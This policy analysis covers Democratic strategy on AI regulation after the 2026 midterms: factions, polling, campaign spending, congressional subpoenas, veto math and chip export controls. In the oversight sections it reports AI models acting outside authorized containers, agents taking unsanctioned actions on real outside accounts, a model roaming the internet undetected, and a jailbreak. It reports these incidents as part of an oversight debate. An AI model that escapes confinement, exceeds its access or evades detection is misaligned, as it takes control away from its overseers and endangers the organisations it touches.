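Advocacy groups complained to Jeffries that the commission's leaders had deep ties to the technology industry, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (January 2026). The complaint is relevant to a ban because a ban would hurt the largest companies most. But Lieu has since written a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a kill switch into their AI systems, and Foushee signed a letter, led by Reps. Delia Ramirez of Illinois and Greg Casar, calling for hearings with AI executives.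 Ansari also signed it, according to Casar's office. The framework will probably include outside testing and emergency powers. A permanent ban is less likely, because Lieu has said that an AI plan needs a consensus, and there is none on a ban.

### The groups within the party

In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to split into several groups on AI, not just moderates and progressives. Sanders leads the progressives, who favor moratoriums and worker protections. Business-friendly Democrats often prefer milder versions of these ideas, such as pacing the development of advanced AI instead of banning it.

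Another group wants to begin with measures most people already accept, such as turning the disclosure rules of California and New York into federal law or limiting addictive features aimed at children. The newsletter also describes Democrats who have adopted the demands of AI safety lobbyists, mainly independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports. Many members are new to the subject. Some will follow lobbyists' advice, while others will study AI quickly and propose something unexpected.

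These groups overlap a good deal. Jacobs joined Casar in August to propose a tax program meant to protect workers from AI. Hashim and Irwin reported that she and Beyer have also previewed a bill for a federal agency that would set standards and an "emergency switch" for shutting down models. Both disliked the FRONTIER Act because it would override state laws. Jacobs could reasonably support a tax, a shutdown power and talks with China without supporting a ban.

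The progressives' economic plans may attract members who find talk of human extinction far-fetched. In June Sanders announced a plan for the federal government to take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies through a public fund. The fund could pay dividends to the public, as Alaska does with oil revenue, or help pay for programs such as Medicare. The president would nominate people to the companies' boards, and the Senate would have to approve them. Sanders had an unlikely potential ally in Trump, who said he would discuss government stakes with AI companies.

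But the fund would weaken the government's incentive to enforce a ban. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money whenever it stopped OpenAI from releasing a product, and so would every household that received a dividend. Public board members could block harmful decisions, as Sanders argues, but after a few years of payments voters might prefer the dividends. Congress could reduce this conflict by giving the power to stop a model to an agency that receives no money from the fund.

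Ruben Gallego, Arizona's junior senator, has proposed a public jobs program modeled on the New Deal for people who lose work to AI. This kind of plan assumes that AI will keep advancing and that the government should help people cope with the results. A pause would instead delay some job losses and any productivity gains. The party could do both, but members who expect a pause to fail have good reason to work on the jobs program first.

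Progressives disagree about whether to stop AI or take it over. At an April conference for organizers who oppose the power of the big technology companies, some participants argued for a "people's AI" outside those companies' control (Jackson 2026, *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*). A publicly owned frontier model would need the large training runs that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause.

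Hashim and Irwin called that bill a radical position that was "nevertheless gaining traction," and a month later Irwin thought bans on superintelligence could get serious consideration in the new Congress. But a Democratic insider told the newsletter, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." A single anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the many competing bills Democrats have produced.

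None of these groups can easily block a bill in the new House. If Ansari and like-minded members thought a testing bill was too weak, they would need 43 Democrats to vote it down, and more if some Republicans supported it. Moderates would need the same number to defeat a pause.

### New members and possible presidential candidates

The Democrats who enter Congress in January will shift the balance among these groups in different directions. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, is one of the clearest additions to Ansari's side. Irwin contrasts him with Adam Hamilton, who won in Kansas on a moderate, religious platform. Democrats also took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. The winners will have to defend many of those seats in 2028, and lower electricity bills are easier to explain to swing voters than a ban on a technology that does not yet exist.

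Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in San Francisco, knows more about AI law than most of his new colleagues. As a state senator he wrote SB 53, California's law on frontier models, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill in 2024. Both bills set conditions for building frontier models but did not ban them. Wiener is likely to have the most influence in the negotiations over outside testing and state authority.

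Gallego is the best evidence that support for some kind of ban extends beyond the party's left. He held Ansari's House seat before her and won his Senate race in 2024, when Trump carried Arizona. In late November he called on Congress to outlaw AI that trains itself and to require safety checks on new models, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). He also wants a deal with China and Russia similar to an arms control agreement.

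Gallego's ban resembles Casar's priority of banning recursive self-improvement, so they might write a bill together. Gallego's ban is narrower than what Ansari asked for, since a company could still use human researchers to build ever more capable models. A careless definition of AI that trains itself could also forbid ordinary practices, such as using one model's answers to train another.

Sanders wants the next presidential campaign to settle the matter. When he unveiled his bill in September, he said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now," Wu reported. Democrats were already divided last December, when Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) found possible candidates taking opposing positions on AI. One camp wanted the party to embrace AI to beat China and win the jobs that come with data centers.

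Several Democrats often mentioned for 2028 now hold widely different positions on AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wants a national moratorium on new data centers. Ro Khanna wants inspections and safety standards agreed with China, and Chris Murphy has worked on liability. Newsom commissioned the California report that recommends independent monitors and an emergency shutdown power. Gallego's plan comes closest to banning a type of AI development, although a primary could push others further.

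A presidential candidate who promises a ban can do more for it than most members of Congress, because a president can sign the bill. But a Democratic president couldn't sign one until January 2029. Ansari asked for action two years earlier, on the first day of the new Congress, and a voter who takes Coxon's warning literally would see those two years as a large part of the time left.

### What the polls measure

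The Axios column *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (August 2026) said that the party had not yet set out a vision for AI, and that AI was not a top issue for most voters except where it affected electricity costs. In NBC's November exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, which suggests that voters' interest had grown since August or that the columnist had underestimated it.

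That figure combines two subjects. A voter angry about a noisy data center, a voter who feared human extinction, and an electrician who wanted more data centers because they provide work could all have given the same answer. Gage takes the number from Politico and does not give the full question or the sample size. The poll is decent evidence that AI was on voters' minds, but it does not show which law they want Congress to pass.

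The Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity and the polling Lieu cites on shutdown switches do not measure support for a ban either. A shutdown switch, for example, is useful only if the system is running.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of voters want outside testing, 55 percent want slower development, and 30 percent want a permanent ban. A poll that asked only whether the government should do more to control AI might get a yes from nearly 80 percent, and Ansari, Lieu and Trahan could all cite that result. A useful poll for Congress would ask about each policy separately and mention what people would give up.

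### What campaign money bought

Groups that focus on AI spent $72.3 million on independent campaigning in the midterms, according to figures that Gage compiled through November 6. The industry's allies spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, or about 61 percent of the total. Voters had heard both sides' arguments since at least the summer. In June, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) described heavy spending and heated rhetoric that reflected rival visions within the AI industry.

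The largest pro-industry network was Leading the Future, which opposes most regulation and wants one federal law to override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The network lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage counts, though it backed winners in safe seats. One of those losses was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews won a Senate seat after calling her Republican opponent "Data Center Darline."

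Much of the money on the other side came from the AI company Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First. That network supports binding rules for frontier developers and backs candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won, including Wiener, but four of the five Republicans Gage names lost. That leaves fewer Republicans in Congress who are indebted to the network, when supporters of regulation need Republican votes in the Senate. The results are also not a mandate for Ansari's program, since Anthropic builds the kind of models that a pause would stop.

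Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates they considered too friendly to AI companies. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but both groups targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so they opposed ten people. Nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party, and Gage warns that most of them might have lost anyway.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. His defeat may worry his former colleagues more, because a Democratic wave cannot explain an incumbent's loss in a safe Democratic seat. If Guardrails Alliance can make AI money a liability in such districts, Democrats there will have a strong reason to vote for strict rules. However, according to Gage, the groups it belongs with mostly object to who controls AI, not to the technology. They may care more about taxing or breaking up the companies than about banning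 superintelligence.

The industry also won a close contest in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. The new majority therefore includes at least one Democrat whom the industry helped.

Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. Democrats from close districts who cosponsor the next version of the ban bill can expect the group to spend some of that money on advertisements against them.

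## Hearings, subpoenas and letters to AI companies

Democrats can investigate AI companies without 60 Senate votes or Trump's signature. From January, committees with Democratic majorities can demand internal records, question executives under oath and publish what they learn. They cannot fine a company or halt a model, which would require a law. But many of the bills Democrats are drafting depend on facts that only the companies have, such as how often their models act outside their limits. A subpoena is Congress's strongest tool for getting those facts.

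### From a letter to a subpoena

An inquiry usually starts with a letter asking for documents or a briefing. Companies often cooperate because a private meeting lets them explain themselves and stay on good terms with lawmakers. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff separate classified briefings on their newest models and the implications for critical infrastructure security. A committee aide called this "proactive engagement," according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

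If a request fails, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Many House committees let the chair sign one without a vote. Senate committees more often require either the consent of their senior minority member or a committee vote, which the majority can win. Staff may question a witness privately for hours before any public hearing. The private session often produces more information because House members at a public hearing usually ask questions in five-minute turns, which leaves each member little time to pursue an evasive answer.

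A witness who lies under oath about something important commits perjury. A separate law makes it a crime to lie in a committee's investigation even without an oath, so swearing in a witness increases the public effect more than the legal risk.

Companies cannot refuse a subpoena just because the records contain trade secrets. Committees often agree to read such material in private or accept redactions, but they don't have to. Under the Fifth Amendment, an executive can decline to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. Corporations don't have this right, so the company must still produce its records.

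The courts require a congressional investigation to serve a legislative purpose. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not expose people's private affairs just for the sake of it. An inquiry into AI safety should pass that test easily, given how many AI bills members have written.

### When a witness refuses

If someone defies a subpoena, the full House can hold them in contempt by a simple majority vote. It then refers the case to the US attorney in Washington for prosecution. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $100,000 fine. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, served four months in 2024 for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol.

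But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. When a Democratic House held two of Trump's cabinet members in contempt in 2019, his Justice Department declined to charge them. The department might be more willing to charge an AI executive than a cabinet member, but Democrats cannot count on it.

A chamber can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, which can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not question him until June 2021. House subpoenas expire with the Congress that issued them, so a company that went to court in spring 2027 might be able to avoid complying until January 2029. The House and Senate also have an old power to arrest people who defy them, but neither has used it since the 1930s.

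Most companies comply long before this point because a public fight with Congress worries customers and investors, and withholding records makes a company look guilty.

### The October letter

On October 28, 2026, the senior Democrats on House committees that handle AI wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Claims Journal reported that the signers, including Zoe Lofgren of the Science Committee, asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools had taken actions their designers did not intend. Lofgren and Frank Pallone of Energy and Commerce both announced the letter.

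The letter also asked the companies to report safety incidents and "misalignment" to Congress within 48 hours, according to the releases carried by Targeted News Service. Misalignment is when a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. The 48-hour limit seems to apply to reporting each incident rather than to answering the letter. It is stricter than the deadlines in the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, but unlike those bills, the letter would not bind the companies. None of the five companies appears to have published a reply.

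An earlier exchange shows how little a company must give a minority party. On August 10, Rep. Greg Casar and dozens of other members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organizations' systems. OpenAI received 23 questions, due by August 24, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. The letter, published by Casar's office, also cited a report from Britain's AI Security Institute. During the institute's security tests, agents running on an OpenAI model had twice taken unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts, though the task did not require it.

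Both companies answered in part, but neither released the logs the members wanted, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions. In one, he asked how many times in the past year a model that Anthropic was using internally had acted outside its authorized container, the software environment meant to confine it. That number would help Congress decide whether to extend Lieu's bill to internal use, which it does not cover. Casar set a new deadline of September 15 but could not enforce it.

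The companies may have had good reasons not to publish the logs, which could reveal security flaws or customers' data. A committee can address these concerns by reading the logs in private.

If Lofgren and Pallone become chairs in January, they can send the same questions with much more authority.

| Task | In the minority | As committee chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Getting records | Ask for them | Subpoena them |
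| Questioning executives | Invite them to talk | Order them to testify |
| Dealing with false answers | Criticize the company; the law on lying to Congress may not apply | Refer the case for prosecution |
| Dealing with a refusal | Publicize it | Seek a contempt vote or a court order |

Lofgren has already begun to prepare. On November 12 she told more than 30 companies, people and federal agencies to preserve their records, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). She warned that Congress might treat a failure to do so as deliberate obstruction. The letters cover much more than AI, and one went to the minerals company USA Rare Earth. But early notice is especially useful with AI companies, because they may routinely delete the bulky logs of what their AI agents did.

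### Casar's demand for testimony under oath

The week of the election, Casar said that AI executives should testify under oath. He had made the same demand in an August letter to Speaker Mike Johnson, in which Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for open hearings with independent experts and the chief executives of the largest AI companies. According to the letter, an OpenAI model had roamed the internet undetected for days, and Anthropic had taken months to detect its own models' attacks. The members wanted to know what had caused the incidents and whether the companies had been negligent.

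Casar needs a committee chair to call the hearings because the Progressive Caucus, which he leads, has no subpoena power. Judging by the October letter, Lofgren and Pallone seem to want much of the same information, but committees still have to organize before anyone can set a date. If Congress creates a joint select committee on AI, it might hold some of these hearings instead.

Some Republicans may help Democrats question AI companies. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, joined Delia Ramirez in requesting a briefing from OpenAI on August 3, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Senators from both parties also sent OpenAI questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

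A chief executive's testimony attracts television coverage, but the executive may know little about how an agent escaped. Committees would probably learn more by first interviewing the engineers who read the logs, then asking the chief executive to explain any contradictions. Former employees could also help, because a nondisclosure agreement is not a valid reason to defy a congressional subpoena. In late October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers after the company fired three safety researchers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute, and a committee could question both sides under oath.

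### What Jensen Huang's testimony brought out

On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the smuggling of advanced AI chips into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also asked about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who is suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

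Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. His testimony weakens the argument that existing controls work well enough, while Congress is considering stricter ones in the annual defense bill. Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken any rules.

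He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was briefly out as chief executive in November. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about the chief executive's return. Congress learned in one morning, from a private citizen, about contacts the White House might not have revealed for years.

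The hearing could not establish whether Huang was telling the whole truth. Some lawmakers accused him of lying about Nvidia's sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), while a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. To settle the matter, investigators would have to compare his answers with sales and shipping records and with what he told House members during more than 11 hours of private questioning two days earlier.

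Republicans ran this hearing, and both parties questioned Huang sharply. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia's board members. The committee authorized a subpoena for Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat and its likely next chair, can continue the investigation in January with some Republican support.

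### The White House and the AI companies

At the hearing, Warren said Huang had put profits ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him. Democrats will probably ask similar questions about the administration's dealings with other AI companies. Robert Garcia, who should take over the House Oversight Committee, would have the broadest authority to ask them.

Committees could examine Nvidia's August 2025 agreement to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses, and the donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft to Trump's White House ballroom. They could also ask how the Commerce Department decided to take Anthropic's most powerful models offline in June, and whether it would have treated a company closer to the president the same way. None of this proves that anyone received a favor, and companies give money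 to presidents of both parties. To prove one, investigators would need to find a decision that officials changed after a payment or a call.

Trump can claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some advice and discussions confidential, and officials can delay for months. Records are easier to get from the companies. If an executive emailed a White House aide about a license, the company probably still has a copy, and a president has a weaker claim to secrecy over conversations with outsiders than with his own staff.

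### Whether hearings lead to laws

A Senate investigation of Backpage, a classified advertising website that sex traffickers used, led to a law. In 2015 a subcommittee subpoenaed the company's records, but its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, refused to hand them over. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to enforce the subpoena in court, and a judge ordered him to comply. The records showed that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that an ad was selling a child, then published the rest of the ad. In early 2018 Congress passed a law removing some of Section 230's legal protection for websites that help sex traffickers, and Trump signed it that April.

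The law was less successful than the investigation. Federal agents had used older laws to shut down Backpage days before Trump signed the new one, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal offense only once.

An investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had a much weaker result. House Democrats spent 16 months on it, collected more than a million documents and questioned all four chief executives under oath in July 2020. The House Judiciary Committee approved six bills in 2021. Democrats then held the White House and both chambers, but the four bills that would have restricted how the companies do business never reached a vote of the full House. Congress passed only the two mildest bills, on merger fees and on where states can sue, as part of a year-end spending bill. Lofgren, whose district is in Silicon Valley, opposed the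 toughest bills.

The Backpage investigators found shocking conduct that one company had concealed, and proposed a fairly narrow change. The other inquiry also found damaging evidence, but its bills threatened the profits of four of the world's richest companies. An AI inquiry would therefore be more likely to produce a rule on reporting incidents than a ban on superintelligence, especially if it found that a company had hidden an incident. General warnings from executives are unlikely to be enough. In 2023 Altman told senators that the government should license the most powerful AI models, but Congress did not act.

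The Backpage law came about two and a half years after the subpoena. An AI investigation that began in January 2027 and moved at that pace would produce a law in mid-2029, after Trump has left office. A disaster could shorten that timeline a lot. Raymond James analyst Ed Mills told Reuters that a crisis might build enough support to overcome a president's opposition. If one happens, committees that have already questioned the companies will be able to write a better law than those starting from nothing.

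## The Trump administration's position and the routes to a law

Any AI law passed before January 2029 needs either Trump's consent or enough Republican votes to override his veto. He has spent much of his term trying to remove state rules on AI, and before the midterms he promised to veto Democrats' bills. But his administration has forced a leading AI company to take its two best models offline, and on December 3 he signed a law that makes data centers pay more for the electricity grid. His record offers some clues about which AI rules he would accept.

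### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, without federal rules to replace them. Senate Republicans tied their version to federal broadband money. Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then tried to save it by cutting the ban to five years and adding exceptions. Blackburn backed out, and the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost.

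The White House next tried to put the ban into the annual defense bill, as Trahan recounts. When that failed too, Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025, creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome, threatened those states with the loss of some broadband funding, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules.

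The White House released its legislative framework for AI in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development but to leave states some powers, such as protecting children and deciding where data centers can go. It also advised Congress against creating a new federal regulator for AI. That advice conflicts with the Sanders–Casar bill, which would create a new department, but is compatible with the FRONTIER Act, which would give the new duties to the Commerce Department.

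An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and Congress has passed few statutes on AI. California, New York and Illinois still have their laws on frontier AI developers. The surest way for the administration to override them is an act of Congress, which will soon require Democratic votes. The need for those votes may be the Democrats' best leverage in negotiations.

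### The June order and the Anthropic shutdown

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that lets AI companies volunteer their frontier models for government review before release. The administration kept the details of the review confidential. In a September letter released by ARI (2026), 28 groups asked Trump to publish them. The signers ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation. They argued that showing the details only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller ones, and that Congress needed to see them to write a good law.

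Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to an August letter from five Democratic senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The department first cited an undisclosed security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safety limits.

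The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 model after talks with the administration.

Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida joined California Democrats Ted Lieu and Sam Liccardo in asking what legal authority and evidence the department had relied on for its decision, according to the Office of Congressman Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The five senators asked whether officials had ever pressed a company to change a model by raising the prospect of export controls. They warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice, citing a Chinese lab whose share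 price roughly doubled after the shutdown. The share price reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure how many customers switched.

The senators concluded that a predictable review system needs a statute, but the administration may not want one. Current law lets officials choose which model to restrict, when, and on what evidence. The FRONTIER Act would give them a clear power to suspend a model, but only in an emergency. Trump might welcome the clearer authority or resent the limits on it. The June episode shows that his officials think some models are too risky to leave on the market, which gives Trahan and Obernolte a basis for seeking his support.

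### What Trump has said since September

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He described AI development as a race with China and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reported. Trump dislikes the word "artificial," which to him suggests something that isn't real, so he now prefers "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general.

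Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Three days after the vote, he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but gave no details. His officials have played down November's outages. Vice President JD Vance told Fox News that "we don't see a crisis coming down," but added that the government had to be prepared for everything.

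Trump signed the data-center law, BAAJA, but a Republican Congress passed it and he had asked for it, so his signature does not show that he has dropped his veto threat. The first test of that threat will come in 2027, when Democrats send him a bill he did not ask for. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects strong opposition from an administration with a hands-off policy on AI. "Hands-off" describes the administration's view of legislation well but is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic in June.

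### How many Republicans Democrats need

Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and 260 House seats, a count that Chastain (2026), in *Democrats Expand House Majority to 260 Seats After Minnesota Recount*, also gives. If no Democrat defects and every member votes, they need this much Republican help:

| Step | Republicans needed | Republicans in the chamber | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 4 | 44 | 9% |
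| Override a veto in the House | 30 | 173, with two races open | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 11 | 44 | 25% |

The two undecided races are Louisiana runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). If Democrats win both, they will need only 28 House Republicans to join them in overriding a veto.

For each Democrat who votes no, a bill's sponsors need one more Republican. Some Democrats will probably vote no on AI bills, judging by the splits over BAAJA and Trahan's first draft. If five Democratic senators opposed a testing bill, its sponsors would need nine Republicans to end debate and 16 to override a veto.

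Absences make it easier to override a veto, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting. If 20 House Republicans stayed away, 415 members would vote and 277 votes would be enough, so Democrats would need 17 Republican votes instead of 30. A Republican who is afraid to defy Trump openly can help by missing the vote. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so absences don't help there.

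### Bills Trump might sign

The simplest route is a bill that Trump would sign or let become law without his signature. The two laws he has signed that restrict AI or its infrastructure both had Republican sponsors and gave him something he wanted. The Take It Down Act let him act against a form of abuse that almost nobody defends, and BAAJA sped up permits for energy projects.

This route suits bills on electricity costs, children's use of chatbots, and disclosure of how much power and water data centers use. Voters in both parties care about these subjects, and none of the bills would stop a company from building a better model. Josh Hawley of Missouri has already sponsored the GUARD Act on chatbots and children. Democrats could also offer Trump a bill that writes his June review into law, with published standards and a right of appeal. Companies and officials would know the rules, and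 Trump could claim the idea as his own.

Making the review mandatory would be the hard part. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the veto threat as a chance to pass lighter rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that such rules could address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A light bill might require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents but leave testing voluntary. Trahan would probably see that as a retreat, since even the July version of her bill was much stricter.

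Republicans have written several bills on rogue AI that Democrats could support. Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu. Mike Lawler of New York and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the federal standards agency would write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access. John Kennedy of Louisiana wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a way for people to shut down their systems. The Republican-controlled Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in September, Giella reported.

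Hawley, who has sponsored two liability bills, could also help there. The administration accepts some liability for developers but not open-ended liability, so a bill that held only careless developers liable would have a better chance than one like Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would also hold careful developers liable.

### Overriding a veto

Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of ordinary vetoes since 1789. In December 2025 Trump vetoed a bill to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado, which both chambers had passed without opposition. The House tried to override the veto in January 2026, but the vote of 248 to 177 fell well short of the required two-thirds because most Republicans who had not opposed the bill would not defy the president.

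Thirty-five Republicans did, though, and that many would be enough in the new House because it will have so many more Democrats. But the Republicans most likely to cross Trump often came from competitive districts, and Democrats have just won dozens of those. Most of the remaining Republicans have more to fear from a Trump-backed primary challenger than from a Democrat. The AI industry would also lobby them much harder than anyone lobbied against the pipeline.

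In the Senate, Democrats would need 11 Republican votes, a quarter of all Republicans there. Hawley and Kennedy are plausible votes for some AI rules. Jim Banks of Indiana and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania have pushed for tighter controls on chip exports, but a senator who wants to keep chips from China may not want to regulate American developers. Even if all four voted yes, Democrats would need seven more.

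An override is therefore most realistic for bills that Republicans have already supported in large numbers, such as those on children, electricity costs or chips. Trump is also least likely to veto those bills. Congress could override a veto of a testing bill if his popularity fell sharply or an AI system caused a disaster. Most voters think the administration and Congress take the risks of AI too lightly, according to an October poll that Claims Journal cites, but few Republican voters may care enough to punish their senator for supporting Trump on the issue.

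### Chip controls in the defense bill

Attaching an AI measure to the annual defense bill gives a nervous Republican another reason to vote for it, since the bill also authorizes military pay and weapons. Congress is now using this route for chips. In July members moved to add three measures aimed at China to the bill, and Beijing denounced them, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports on both versions.

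The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions, would bar American companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and would also cover Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in overseas data centers. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls. These details come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

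Tim Scott of South Carolina, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to approve the measures. He did so on December 3, shortly before questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico, says this was the first time Scott had signaled support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and they could release the final text within days. Neither chamber has passed that text.

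A similar attempt failed a year earlier, when Congress left the GAIN AI Act, also from Banks, out of the defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, but the scandal over Huang has since weakened the company's position in Washington. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML could service restricted machines in China with US government permission.

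Public opinion favors the controls too. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). But Trump vetoed a defense bill in 2020. If this one reaches him after December 22, this Congress will end before his time to act on it runs out. He could then kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

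Democrats will hold every committee chair when Congress writes the next defense bill in 2027, so they can put AI rules into the first draft. But the 44 Republican senators could block a defense bill that they thought Democrats had overloaded, then accuse Democrats of failing the troops. The measures with the best chance are those clearly linked to security, such as shutdown powers, reporting of AI cyberattacks, and tests of models that the military buys. Trahan's full testing system is harder to include, though leaders can attach anything both parties accept.

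The chip deal shows that Congress can limit the technology industry through a must-pass bill, but it is weaker evidence that Republicans would accept a testing requirement in such a bill. The chip measures restrict what American companies may sell to a rival, which fits Trump's view of AI as a race, while rules on what those companies may build at home do not fit that view.

Democrats could use funding bills for smaller requests, such as more staff for CAISI or a ban on an agency spending money to sue states over AI laws. The ban would normally last only as long as the funding, usually a year. If Trump vetoed such a bill, part of the government could shut down, and the parties would fight over who was to blame.

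### Trading federal rules for preemption

Democrats could offer the White House a single national set of AI rules for companies in place of many state ones, which it has failed to get through a budget bill, a defense bill and an executive order. In return, the federal rules would be mandatory. The FRONTIER Act and the June draft before it were both attempts at this trade, and the backlash against the draft shows how politically damaging it is for a Democrat to propose one.

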